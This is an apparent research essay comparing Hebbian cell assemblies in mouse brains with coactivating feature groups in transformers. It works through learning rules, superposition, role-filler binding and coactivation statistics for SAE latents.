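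The assemblies responded more reliably to repeated showings of a film than random groups of the same size did, and their activity was a more accurate guide to what the mouse was watching. Wagner-Carena and colleagues did not find markedly stronger direct excitatory connections within an assembly, but they did find significantly stronger indirect inhibition of other assemblies. The inhibition is indirect because an excitatory neuron can inhibit another neuron only by exciting an inhibitory neuron that connects to it.

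Either internal excitation or external inhibition could define an assembly. Suppose an image weakly excites the members of two assemblies, A and B. With internal excitation, the members of A fire together because they excite each other. With external inhibition, they fire together because A becomes slightly more active than B and silences it. Both kinds of wiring produce the same coactivation, but they differ in whether they complete a partial pattern. If a few members of A fire without an image, internal excitation activates the rest. External inhibition only suppresses B, so the rest of A fires only if B had been inhibiting it and some other input excites it. Artificial networks could use either arrangement, since their weights can be positive or negative.

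Other work on inhibition in the visual cortex is mixed. *Stimulus encoding by specific inactivation of cortical neurons* (2024) reports that an image activates one set of neurons and inactivates another, probably through selective inhibition, which fits the idea of rival groups. In *Functional specificity of recurrent inhibition in visual cortex*, Znamenskiy, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured connections from one common type of inhibitory cell and found that it most strongly inhibits the excitatory neurons that drive it and share its visual preferences, so the inhibition would fall on a group's own members. This may be compatible with the results of Wagner-Carena and colleagues, because they grouped neurons by joint firing, not by preference, and because there are several types of inhibitory cell.

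Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues, in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025), gave mice foot shocks in a new chamber, permanently labelled the neurons that had been active, and a week later reconstructed the connections from hippocampal area CA3 to area CA1 in three of the mice. If learning had shaped these connections by Hebb's rule, labelled CA3 neurons should have favoured labelled CA1 neurons, but they didn't. About 85 per cent of the labelled CA3 neurons' contacts were with unlabelled neurons, and the proportion was similar for unlabelled CA3 neurons.

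Learning had still changed the synapses. Labelled CA3 neurons had about 1.6 times as many contact points that serve several receiving sites at once, and this increase did not occur in mice that visited the chamber without shocks. The receiving sites also had a median volume about 30 per cent larger, which usually indicates a stronger synapse. But they were larger whether or not the receiving neuron had been active. Hebb's rule requires activity in both neurons, whereas here activity in the sending neuron seems to have been enough to enlarge the receiving sites.

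Uytiepo and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that only 16 per cent of the CA1 neurons active while mice learn a fear are active again when they recall it. Their own method labelled about 9 per cent of neurons. If learning and recall each activated 9 per cent independently, 9 per cent of the first group would be active again by chance, so 16 per cent is above chance, but most of the group stays inactive during recall.

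### How much do the wiring results count against Hebb?

The labelling in the hippocampal study is imperfect. Fos marks only neurons whose activity passes a threshold, and the method labelled about 2.5 per cent of neurons even in untrained mice. If the same background is present among the 9 per cent labelled after training, only about 72 per cent of labelled neurons were labelled because of the training. Only 52 per cent of labelled pairs (0.72 × 0.72) would then consist of two such neurons, so a real preference of 30 per cent would appear as about 16 per cent. The labelling could therefore hide a modest preference, but probably not a strong one, since the study detected the other changes with the same labels.

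When and where connections are measured also matters. Uytiepo and colleagues cite imaging that suggests CA3 and CA1 neurons active in the same episode do connect preferentially soon after learning, so a Hebbian phase may have passed by the seventh day. They also examined connections from one area to another, whereas completion in Hebb's account depends on connections within a group. Abatis and colleagues used electrical recordings in the amygdala and found that fear conditioning strengthens synapses between engram neurons (*Fear learning induces synaptic potentiation between engram neurons in the rat lateral amygdala*). Grasso, Corteze and Schmidt (2025) report structural signs of Hebb's rule in another hippocampal pathway (*Connectomic traces of Hebbian plasticity in the entorhinal-hippocampal system*).

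Learning may also strengthen only a few synapses. An assembly of 14 neurons has 182 possible one-way connections, 13 of them from any given member. If learning doubled the strength of one member's 13 connections and left the rest unchanged, the average strength would rise by only 7 per cent, which a comparison of averages could easily miss. That one neuron might still be able to trigger recall of the group. This fits the finding that only about 8 per cent of the neurons in an imprinted group could trigger its recall.

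A simulation, in which every connection is known, can give some idea of how much wiring explains. In *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity*, Ecker and colleagues detected assemblies among 186,665 simulated neurons and measured how much knowing a neuron's connections reduced uncertainty about whether it belonged to a given assembly. Shared input from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex, reduced uncertainty the most, by up to 30 per cent. Connections within the cortical network reduced it by up to 22 per cent, and the placement of synapses on the neuron by up to 10 per cent. The connections within the network predicted membership better when their synapses clustered on the same branch of the receiving neuron, which a measure of total connection strength would miss.

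The evidence for joint firing and recall is therefore stronger than the evidence for dense mutual excitation. If stimulating two neurons reactivates an ensemble with no image present, some path must connect them to the others, but it could consist of a few strong synapses or pass through neurons outside the ensemble. The recall experiments did not map the stimulated neurons' synapses, and the wiring studies did not test whether activating part of an assembly activates the rest.

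## Can gradient training produce assemblies, and what should interpretability tools then find?

Hebb explained assemblies by a learning rule that strengthens connections between neurons that fire together. Language models are trained by gradient descent instead, which changes a connection when the change reduces the model's error, so joint firing matters only indirectly. Transformers also lack the loops through which Hebb's neurons re-excite one another. If transformers contain assemblies, something in training other than Hebb's rule must produce them, and they must complete themselves without those loops.

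### Does gradient descent strengthen connections between neurons that fire together?

Take a layer that computes $h_b = W h_a$, where $h_a$ is the activity of the sending neurons and $h_b$ the summed input to the receiving ones. For one training example, a Hebbian rule and gradient descent change the weights by

$$\Delta W_{\text{Hebb}} = \eta\, h_b h_a^{\mathsf T}, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{grad}} = -\eta\left[(\nabla_{h_b}\ell)\, h_a^{\mathsf T} + \gamma W\right]$$

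Here $\eta$ is the size of the step, $\ell$ is the error, and $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The Hebbian rule multiplies the sender's activity by the receiver's activity, while gradient descent multiplies it by how much the error would fall if the receiver were more active. Gradient descent therefore strengthens the connection between two neurons that fire together if more activity in the receiver would have reduced the error, and weakens it if less activity would have.

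Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin (2025), in *Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning*, show that the two rules nevertheless come to resemble each other near the end of training. By then the weights have almost stopped changing on average. Since decay keeps pulling them toward zero, the error-driven part of the update, $g$, must push back by an average of $\gamma W$. Multiplying this entry by entry with the average Hebbian update and adding up the results gives

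$$\langle \mathbb{E}[g],\, \mathbb{E}[h_b h_a^{\mathsf T}]\rangle = \gamma\,\langle W,\, \mathbb{E}[h_b h_a^{\mathsf T}]\rangle = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\|h_b\|^2 > 0$$

The last step uses $h_b = W h_a$. A positive result means the error-driven part points at least partly in the Hebbian direction. Hebbian learning makes weights grow, and any update that balances decay must also make them grow.

Koplow and colleagues measured the alignment on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). In a small regression network, it rose from −0.10 without decay to 0.59 with strong decay. In a tiny transformer trained with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, it rose from −0.02 to 0.99. But the alignment still reached 0.50 in the regression network when they replaced the error signal with the output of a random network, from which nothing can be learned. Hebbian-looking updates therefore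 don't show that a network has learned which neurons belong together. Noise during training pushes the alignment in the negative, anti-Hebbian direction, and some or all layers of larger networks were often anti-Hebbian. The networks that generalised best showed little alignment in either direction.

Koplow and colleagues mainly conclude that synapses in the brain that change in a Hebbian way might be following some other rule. Their result gives less support to the idea that training forms assemblies in artificial networks. The Hebbian-looking part of the update cancels against weight decay, so on average it maintains the weights without building new groups. And $W$ connects one layer to the next, so even a truly Hebbian update would create no connections among the neurons of a single layer.

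A 2022 series of posts on "Hebbian natural abstractions" starts from a Hebbian rule and derives what it would learn. Natural abstractions are simplified summaries of the world that many kinds of intelligent agent should converge on. snellessen, who writes the series on Substack, considers a neuron with output $y=\sum_j w_j x_j$ whose weights change in proportion to $x_i y - \rho w_i$, where $\rho$ sets the decay. If the average change is zero, then

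$$\rho\, w = C w$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. So $w$ is an eigenvector of $C$, and under further assumptions it is the first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most. This step has a gap. With a fixed $\rho$, the weights grow without limit if the largest eigenvalue of $C$ is above $\rho$, and they shrink to zero if it is below. Oja's rule, in which decay increases with the neuron's activity, removes the problem and gives the same component.

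For neurons that connect to one another, the same reasoning gives $w_{ij} = \langle x_i x_j\rangle/\rho$, so neurons that usually receive input together end up exciting each other. Hopfield's weights have the same form apart from their scale. Such weights would produce an assembly that could complete itself from a partial cue. However, this result requires connections within the population, and the series is about brains, not gradient descent.

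### Networks in which assemblies do form

Some researchers who simulate brain-like networks argue that standard feedforward networks cannot keep several separately learned concepts active at once, because every concept is a pattern of graded activity over the same units. Activating the patterns for a green apple and a yellow pear together gives their sum, and a yellow apple with a green pear could give the same sum. The neuroscience literature calls this the superposition catastrophe, where "superposition" means simultaneous activity, not the storage of extra features.

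The researchers contrast this with a simulated network of six areas, each with 625 excitatory and 625 inhibitory units. Sparse connections run within areas and in both directions between neighbouring areas. The learning rule strengthens connections between units that are active together and weakens connections between units whose activity is anticorrelated. After 3,000 presentations of paired patterns to the two outermost areas, twelve assemblies formed without any instruction to form groups. Any two shared less than 5 per cent of their units over a wide range of membership thresholds. An assembly could stay active after its input stopped. In one demonstration, a second assembly became active without disturbing the first, but the second faded when its own input stopped.

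This is good evidence that a Hebbian rule can produce assemblies in a network of several areas. It doesn't isolate the rule as the cause, since the simulated network also has loops, inhibition and sparse wiring that standard networks lack. The argument also applies less to transformers than to the simple networks it describes. The sum of two vectors is ambiguous if the parts could be any vectors, but one can usually recover the parts if they come from a fixed dictionary of nearly perpendicular directions and only a few are active. Sparse autoencoders rely on this assumption. A transformer can also keep the apple and the pear at different token positions, though this leaves the harder problem of which colour goes with which fruit.

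An older attempt put the grouping into the training objective. In 2019, Gao, Ascoli and Zhao (2019), in *BEAN*, added a penalty to ordinary gradient training for pairs of neurons that are wired alike but fire differently:

$$L_c = \frac{1}{S N^2}\sum_{s}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,(H_{s,i}-H_{s,j})^2$$

$H_{s,i}$ is the activity of neuron $i$ on training example $s$, and the sums run over $S$ examples and all pairs of $N$ neurons. Neurons in one layer have no direct connections, so Gao and colleagues based the wiring strength $A_{ij}$ on shared targets. $A_{ij}$ is high if $i$ and $j$ both connect strongly to the same neurons in the next layer, whether the connections are positive or negative. Training can reduce the penalty by making such neurons fire alike or by weakening their connections.

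With the penalty, the neurons in the last hidden layer of small image classifiers fell into ten groups, one for each class. Gao and colleagues used a silhouette score, which has a maximum of 1, to measure how cleanly the neurons clustered by their outgoing weights. The score was about 0.9 with the penalty and about 0.5 without it. When they ablated the neurons that preferred a given digit in networks trained with the penalty, the damage was clearly concentrated on that digit. In networks trained without it, a neuron's preferred digit poorly predicted what the network lost.

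These groups are assemblies in Buzsáki's sense, because each has a common reader, the output for its class. But there is no evidence that activating some members would activate the rest. The comparison shows only that small image networks didn't form such groups without a penalty, in one layer and by one measure. We would have to measure modern networks to know whether they do.

### Where could recruitment happen in a transformer?

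Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write the flow of information through a standard language model as two channels. With $h_i^\ell$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, they are

$$h_i^{\ell} \to h_j^{\ell+1}\ \ (i\le j), \qquad h_i^{L} \to p_i \to x_{i+1} \to h_{i+1}^{0}$$

In the first channel, a vector influences the next layer at its own position and, through attention, at later ones. In the second, the final layer $L$ gives probabilities $p_i$ for the next token, the model picks a token $x_{i+1}$, and that token enters the bottom layer. Units in the same layer and position have no connections to each other, and a higher layer can affect a lower one only through a token. This leaves three routes by which an active Beijing feature could activate a yuan feature.

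**Later layers at the same position.** A neuron in the next MLP can respond to the Beijing direction and write the yuan direction into the residual stream. No single weight stores this connection. If $d_B$ is the Beijing direction, $e_Y$ the direction along which one reads the yuan feature, and $u_n$ and $v_n$ the input and output weights of neuron $n$, then for small changes its strength is roughly

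$$w_{B\to Y} \approx \sum_n g_n\,(e_Y\cdot v_n)(u_n\cdot d_B)$$

where $g_n$ is how steeply neuron $n$ responds to its input at that moment. This slope depends on the rest of the text, so Beijing might recruit the yuan in a sentence about prices and not in one about the Olympics.

A Hopfield network reuses the same weights at every update. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a feedforward network can imitate a recurrent one for as many steps as it has layers. But an ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer, so training would have to build the same mutual excitation several times. Looped transformers avoid this by running one set of layers repeatedly. For example, Ouro-2.6B runs 48 layers four times.

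The depth limit matters in practice. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a man who takes his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". It cites work which found that a model's shallow layers hold a mixture of both meanings of "bank" and that only deep layers settle on the river bank. The shallow layers at later words cannot use that result. Tirosh and colleagues cite a related finding that when a model answers a two-step question and finishes the first step in too late a layer, the remaining layers cannot complete the second. Feeding the late result back into an earlier layer corrects up to 66 per cent of these failures. Recruitment could fail in the same way if the Beijing feature appeared in too late a layer.

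**Later positions.** Attention can copy information about Beijing from one token to a later one, where a higher layer activates the yuan feature. The vectors at earlier positions do not change once computed. The model stores what attention needs from them in a memory called the key-value cache, and *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) stresses that attention at later tokens can still read every earlier state. A feature can therefore seem to persist for hundreds of tokens because attention reads the same stored record at each new token.

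Generated text creates a loop. If the model writes "yuan", the word becomes input and passes through all the layers again, and this can continue for as long as the model writes. But Tirosh and colleagues calculate that with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most about 17 bits, while specifying which members of a group of 40 features are active takes 40 bits. The model has to rebuild the group from the word, and could do so even if the features did not influence one another.

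Researchers are now adding the missing downward path. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) describes a method that writes deep states back into a shallow layer of an already trained model. Tirosh and colleagues train models to receive their own previous output distribution together with the chosen token. They tested two-layer networks on tracking five objects through a series of reorderings. A standard transformer solved series of up to six reorderings, even with eight times the usual training, and did no better than chance on series of twelve or more. A network with the feedback path that learned by running step by step solved every length up to sixteen. This shows that feedback loops extend what a shallow network can compute, but not that the network settles into stored patterns. Mozer and colleagues say only that one fully recurrent design "may have attractor dynamics".

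### Correlated features in superposition

Gradient descent can also build correlations into the directions of features, without any excitation between them. The evidence comes from toy models, small networks that squeeze a list of known features into fewer dimensions and rebuild it. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write the rebuilt value of feature $i$ as

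$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j\ne i}\langle w_i, w_j\rangle f_j + b_i\Big)$$

where $f_i$ is the true value, $w_i$ the feature's direction, $b_i$ an offset, and ReLU a function that turns negative numbers into zero. The sum is interference from other active features, which depends on the overlaps $\langle w_i,w_j\rangle$ between directions. In the usual account of superposition, features are rare and unrelated, so this interference is noise, and a negative offset removes it.

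Overlap can help when features usually occur together. Suppose that the Beijing and yuan directions have length 1 and an overlap of 0.6, and that both offsets are −0.6. If both features are present, each comes out as 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1, which is correct. In the rarer case where only Beijing is present, yuan correctly comes out as 0, but Beijing comes out as 0.4 instead of 1.

Prieto and colleagues tested this with the 10,000 most frequent words in a set of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common function words. Each word was one feature, present or absent in a chunk of text. With only 200 dimensions, words of similar meaning formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay, which favours small weights. Keeping 10,000 features apart and filtering the interference requires directions whose squared lengths add up to about 10,000.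 Projecting the data onto its 200 main directions of variation, or principal components, requires a total of only 200. A Hebbian neuron also extracts principal components. So weights can come to reflect which features occur together because this helps with the task, without any rule about joint firing.

Features that exclude each other tend to be stored in opposite directions. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* describes networks that store anticorrelated features in these antipodal pairs. Activating one feature lowers the reading of the other, which resembles inhibition between competing groups of units, although no connection runs between the two features.

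The data can also give separately trained networks the same layout. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the angles between class directions in pairs of toy models that started from different random weights. With six classes in two dimensions, the angles had an average correlation of 0.18 across models when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.92 when all the inputs were correlated. Finding the same cluster of features in two language models would therefore not show that its members work as a unit, since similar training text could have produced the cluster in both.

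Overlap alone is ambiguous too. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), features may share dimensions because they are related, or because they almost never occur together and so seldom interfere. Overlap can also be mistaken for recruitment. If the offsets in the example were −0.2 instead of −0.6, Beijing alone would produce a reading of 0.4 for the yuan without activating it.

### Role-filler products

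"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would activate the same group of word features, so something else has to record who chases whom. The apple and pear pose the same problem. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that trained networks solve it by multiplying each element, or filler, with its position, or role. The representation of a whole input is

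$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

where $f_i\otimes r_i$ is the table of all products between the entries of a filler vector and those of its role vector. $W$ and $b$ turn the summed table into a vector of the right size.

For example, let cats be $(1,0)$, dogs $(0,1)$, subject $(1,0)$ and object $(0,1)$, and ignore the verb. The two sentences then give

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

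Adding the fillers without their roles would give $(1,1)$ both times. Multiplying the first table by the subject vector gives $(1,0)$, the vector for cats, and multiplying the second gives the vector for dogs. Retrieving a filler by supplying its role resembles completion from a cue, except that the table already contains the filler and one multiplication extracts it.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to networks' internal representations, then replaced those representations with the equation's output. The networks' behaviour changed little, both in small networks that manipulate lists and in seven language models. When they edited a model's representation so that "clever" described the object instead of the subject, a model given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" behaved as if it had been given "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The fitted equation also worked for combinations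 of word and role missing from the fitting data, such as "scientist" as a subject. This is evidence against models having a separate, unrelated feature for every such combination, which would also require an enormous number of features.

The most detailed tests used one model, GPT-OSS, on arithmetic, logic, code and language, where roles are easy to define. The roles are less clear in a loose association like Beijing and the yuan. The two accounts may describe different things, with products recording how parts fit together in a given sentence and assemblies linking concepts across many sentences.

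### What each account predicts

The table lists what an experimenter should find under each account. The inhibition row describes the wiring that Wagner-Carena and colleagues found in mouse visual cortex.

| Account | Coactivation | Weights | Activating a part | Ablating a part | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly bound by excitation | Above chance even within one topic; members tend to be all on or all off | Positive in both directions within the group; weak between groups | Recruits the rest once the cue is large enough | Later layers restore the missing members, unless too few remain | Outlasts the cue; fades if enough members are removed |
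| Assemblies separated by inhibition | Members on together; rival groups below chance | Near zero within a group; negative between groups | Suppresses rivals; the rest activate only if they have other input and a rival was holding them back | Rivals become more active; other members may weaken as a result | Lasts only while input continues |
| Independent feature directions | Only what shared topics cause | No systematic connections; correlated features may overlap | Shifts overlapping readings at once; no further recruitment | Other features stay; losses roughly add up | Each feature persists separately, through the stream or attention |
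| Circuit | Members active on inputs that need the computation | Positive or negative, from earlier steps to later ones | Affects later steps, never earlier ones | Disrupts later steps unless there is a backup route | No self-support; later steps depend on earlier ones |
| Role-filler products | Same fillers active in different arrangements | Shared fillers and roles make whole products overlap | A role retrieves its filler; no recruitment | Removes one pairing and leaves the others | As long as the vector remains readable |

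In the taxi example, ablating any one latent caused a drop of 2 percentage points, and ablating all three caused a drop of 40. Independent features would not normally give this result, but either an assembly that restores a missing member or a circuit with three redundant routes to "yuan" would. To tell these two apart, one can ablate the yuan latent in one layer and check whether its counterpart in a later layer still activates. If it does, one can also ablate the Beijing and language latents and check again. The original text has to stay the same throughout, and the ablation has to block any direct route from the word "yuan", because otherwise the word itself might activate the later latent.

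An assembly bound by excitation is also hard to tell from a circuit because every connection in a single pass runs forward. But the members of an assembly should excite each other. The Beijing feature in layer 12 should activate the yuan feature in layer 13, and in a separate run the yuan feature in layer 12 should activate the Beijing feature in layer 13. A circuit that looks up a country's currency would normally work only in the first direction. The test requires both features to exist in both layers, so an experimenter who uses a separate SAE for each layer first has to match latents between the two SAEs.

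A standard SAE might hide a strong assembly by representing it as a single latent. Training rewards the SAE for using few active latents, so if three features almost always occur together, it does better to use one latent for all three. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* discusses this tendency to learn common combinations instead of the underlying features. A search for coactivation among latents would then miss the tightest groups and find only looser ones. An analyst could look for the hidden groups with inputs that would normally activate only some of the members, such as a text about Chinese money that never mentions Beijing, and check whether the latent's direction still describes the model's activity.

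## Do units in trained networks form groups that are active together?

Some units form groups that are active together, but which groups appear depends on how much text researchers use when they count joint activity. Over several hundred tokens, SAE latents form broad groups that match the type of document. On single tokens, only a small fraction of latents form groups, and most are active independently of one another. Neurons are also active together, though some of this may be because they have similar input weights or are active most of the time.

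### How to detect a group

Researchers first set a threshold above which a unit counts as active. For every pair of units, they count the windows of text (single tokens, blocks of text or whole documents) in which both are active. They then correct the count for how often each unit is active overall. They use the corrected scores as edge weights in a graph of the units and run a clustering algorithm to look for sets of units with strong edges among them.

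Suppose that latents A and B are each active on 100 of 10,000 tokens, and that both are active on 40 of them.

| | B active | B inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A active | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| A inactive | 60 | 9,840 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

If the two were independent, B would be active on 1 per cent of A's 100 tokens, so chance predicts one joint activation. The phi coefficient puts the excess on a fixed scale. With $a$ and $b$ for the two counts in the first row of the table (40 and 60) and $c$ and $d$ for the two in the second (60 and 9,840), it is

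$$\phi = \frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} = \frac{40\times 9{,}840-60\times 60}{100\times 9{,}900}\approx 0.39$$

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes-or-no variables. It is 1 if the two latents are always active together, 0 if they are independent, and negative if they are active together less often than expected by chance.

Other measures are also in use, and they can rank the same pairs differently. Jaccard similarity divides the number of tokens on which both latents are active by the number on which at least one is. Simple matching is the share of tokens on which the two are in the same state, whether active or inactive. Normalised mutual information measures how much knowing the state of one latent reduces uncertainty about the other:

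$$\text{normalised MI} = \frac{H_A + H_B - H_{AB}}{\sqrt{H_A H_B}}$$

Here $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the entropies of each latent's state, and $H_{AB}$ is the entropy of the two states taken together. Entropy measures uncertainty and equals $-\sum p\log p$, where $p$ is the share of tokens in each possible state. If the latents are independent, $H_{AB}$ equals $H_A+H_B$ and the score is zero. The table shows the four measures for the example and three other pairs, again over 10,000 tokens.

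| Pair | Phi | Jaccard | Simple matching | Normalised MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each active on 100 tokens, together on 40 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| Each active on 100, together on 1 (chance) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Each active on 5,000, together on 2,500 (chance) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Each active on 5,000, never together | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Simple matching hardly distinguishes the first pair from the second, because rare latents are nearly always both inactive. Jaccard similarity only partly corrects for base rates, since it is higher for two common but unrelated latents than for the pair in the example. Mutual information does not distinguish positive from negative association, and it is highest for two latents that are never active together.

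The clustering step can also introduce errors. Most pairs have weak scores, so researchers usually delete the weak edges before they cluster. Neuman, Smiljanić and Rosvall (2025), in *Reliable data clustering with Bayesian community detection*, warn that this can "impose structure where none exists". They propose a method that decides in one step how many edges to keep and how to cluster the data, and returns one cluster when the data have no real structure. They tested it on synthetic data and on gene activity in the human brain, not on neural networks.

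### Neurons

The best-known grouping of neurons by coactivation comes from *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021). Its practical aim was to find out whether the MLP layers of an ordinary trained transformer could be divided into separate blocks, called experts, with only a few running for any given input. A network with this structure is called a mixture of experts. The experiments mainly used T5, a family of language models with 60 million to 3 billion parameters. In the 700-million-parameter version, 90 per cent of inputs activated fewer than 5 per cent of the neurons. In a network with random weights, about half the neurons are active for a given input.

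To build the groups, Zhang and colleagues gave each pair of neurons an edge with the weight

$$\text{coactivation}(n,m)=\sum_{x} h_n^{(x)}\,h_m^{(x)}\quad\text{over inputs } x \text{ with } h_n^{(x)}>0 \text{ and } h_m^{(x)}>0$$

where $h_n^{(x)}$ is the summed input of neuron $n$ on input $x$, and a neuron is active when this sum is positive. An algorithm then cut the graph into groups of 32 neurons, which made 128 groups in each layer of the 700-million-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues chose the size of 32 as a compromise between speed and accuracy. For each input, a router scored the groups and only the top 20 per cent ran. The table gives the model's accuracy on RACE, a reading comprehension test, where the unmodified model scored 81.3 per cent.

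| How the router scores a group | Random groups | Groups with similar input weights | Coactivation groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the group's actual activity | 80.0 | 80.9 | 80.8 |
| By a small network trained to predict that activity | 75.0 | 78.7 | 79.0 |
| By how well the input matches one randomly chosen member | 29.2 | 41.8 | 54.7 |

The first two rows are weak evidence for groups because so few neurons are active at once that even random groups of 32 work nearly as well, provided the router picks the right groups to run. The third row is stronger evidence because coactivation groups do far better than random ones when a single member represents the whole group. One neuron's response must therefore help predict whether the rest of its group is needed.

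Differences in how often neurons are active may explain part of this advantage. The edge weights are not corrected for these differences, so neurons that are active on most inputs have heavy edges to one another and tend to end up in the same groups. When Zhang and colleagues converted the smallest T5 model, the router selected some groups for more than 80 per cent of inputs and others for fewer than 10 per cent. Inputs that used the same rare group resembled one another much more than they resembled the inputs of other groups. This difference was small for the busiest groups, so the rare groups are better candidates for a specific function.

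Groups with similar input weights did about as well as coactivation groups when the router was a trained network. Two neurons with similar input weights compute similar sums from the same vector, so they will often be active together even though neither affects the other. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024) relies on this to divide the neurons of each MLP layer by their input weights alone, into 128 groups for the language model Mistral and 96 for an image model. It did the same with randomly initialised copies of the models, which is a valuable control because the algorithm returns the requested number of groups from any weights, trained or not. But the method infers joint activity from the weights and does not measure it.

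Other later work measured different things. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) tests how well the activity of neurons, and of groups of neurons, predicts three kinds of function. This measures specialisation, and a group can be specialised even if its members are active at different times. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the size of each neuron's activity over a whole sample of text, then subtracts the neuron's mean over all samples and divides by its standard deviation. Only departures from a neuron's usual level count, so a neuron that is always active no longer looks related to everything. The method also needs no threshold for "active", which is useful because neurons in many models never switch off completely. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had to retrain the language model BERT with a different activation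 function before they could divide it into groups. However, because the method averages over a whole sample, two neurons can look related without ever having been active on the same token.

### Groups over long stretches of text

Latents are easier than neurons to classify as active or inactive, because an SAE sets most of them to exactly zero. *The Geometry of Concepts* found the code-and-mathematics group among about 16,000 SAE latents from Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. An average of 41 latents were active per token. The researchers ran 50,000 documents through the model and took up to four blocks of 256 tokens from each. They counted two latents as coactive if both exceeded an activity of 1 in the same block, even on different tokens.

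They called the resulting groups lobes, by analogy with the brain. When they asked the algorithm for three lobes instead of two, it mainly divided the English-language lobe. One part was most active on short messages and dialogue, such as chat rooms and parliamentary proceedings, and the other on scientific papers. The researchers repeated the analysis with five measures of coactivation, including phi, Jaccard similarity and simple matching, and found the code-and-mathematics lobe with all five.

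The lobes also correspond to the directions of the latents in activation space. The researchers clustered the latents again using only the angles between their directions, and the agreement between the two sets of clusters was 954 standard deviations above the result for shuffled labels. Phi gave the closest match of the five measures. A simple classifier could also predict a latent's lobe from its direction, with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions. These figures leave little doubt that latents active in the same documents tend to have similar directions. They don't test whether the latents divide naturally into two or three groups, because the clustering algorithm places every latent in a lobe and the researchers chose the number of lobes.

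Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, built much smaller groups over a similarly long window. They wanted to know what a model would learn from preference data, which consist of pairs of answers with one marked as better. Large dictionaries tend to split one behaviour among several narrow latents, so they first grouped the latents. Their dictionary had about 65,000 latents and came from a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been through instruction training. (The main text and the appendix disagree about which layer the dictionary describes and which texts it was trained on.)

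For each pair of latents, the researchers computed the normalised mutual information between whether one was active anywhere in a sample and whether the other was. They kept the top 1 per cent of pairs as edges and ran the Leiden algorithm, which looks for groups with many more edges inside them than between them. They discarded groups of fewer than four latents, which left 814 groups. One group responds to texts about Judaism and Christianity, including scripture, doctrine and worship.

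Two of these choices affect how to interpret the groups. Keeping the top 1 per cent of pairs always produces the same number of edges, about 21 million here, even if no pair is related. Mutual information also doesn't distinguish positive from negative association, so an edge can join latents that activate together less often than chance. According to the appendix, the texts were a mixture of chatbot conversations and general documents. A latent active in every conversation and another active in every general document would never activate together but would receive the highest possible score. The problem mainly affects common latents. Two latents that are each active in 1 per cent of samples, but never in the same sample, would score only about 0.002.

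Bhalla and colleagues predicted from the preference data which groups would become more or less active in the model's answers after training. Their predictions explained about 90 per cent of the variation in the observed changes. The predictions could have worked just as well if each group merely collected latents on one topic, so the result does not show that the members of a group work together.

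### Why the window matters

Counting by block and counting by token can give opposite answers about whether two latents are active together. Suppose a collection has 1,000 blocks of 256 tokens, and 100 of the blocks contain code. One latent is active on opening brackets and another on the word "return", each on five tokens in every code block and nowhere else. Phi is 1 when counting by block, because both latents are active in every code block and in no other block. It is about −0.002 when counting by token, because they are never active on the same token.

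A long window can also hide simultaneous use. Take the earlier pair, each active on 1 per cent of tokens, with a phi of 0.39. If their activity is scattered at random through the text, each latent is active at least once in a share of blocks equal to

$$1-0.99^{256}\approx 0.92$$

Most blocks then contain both latents whether or not they are related, and phi computed by block falls to about 0.15. Long windows therefore work well for detecting latents that share a topic but poorly for latents that are common everywhere and active on the same tokens.

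### Groups on single tokens

In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom measured how often each pair of latents was active on the same token, and compared this with the rate expected if the two were independent. They used seven dictionaries of 768 to 49,152 latents for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and others for Gemma-2-2b. Many pairs were active together less often than expected, and some more often. They concluded that most latents are independent and that a small fraction form groups.

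To find the groups, they scored each pair of latents by Jaccard similarity and raised the threshold for keeping an edge until the largest connected group had at most 200 latents. This left most latents with no edges. In Gemma-2-2b, many latents are active on the marker that opens every text. This at first produced strong coactivation, so they excluded such markers from the counts.

One group of latents in Gemma-2-2b is active on the word "of" in expressions of quantity. One latent is active in all of these cases, while others are active specifically on "one of" a stated number, "some of" or "all of". Intermediate quantities activate a mixture of the "some of" and "all of" latents. The text tends to contain a phrase like "many of" when the "some of" latent is stronger, and a phrase like "almost all of" when the "all of" latent is stronger. These two latents are active together because their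 combination carries a meaning that neither has alone.

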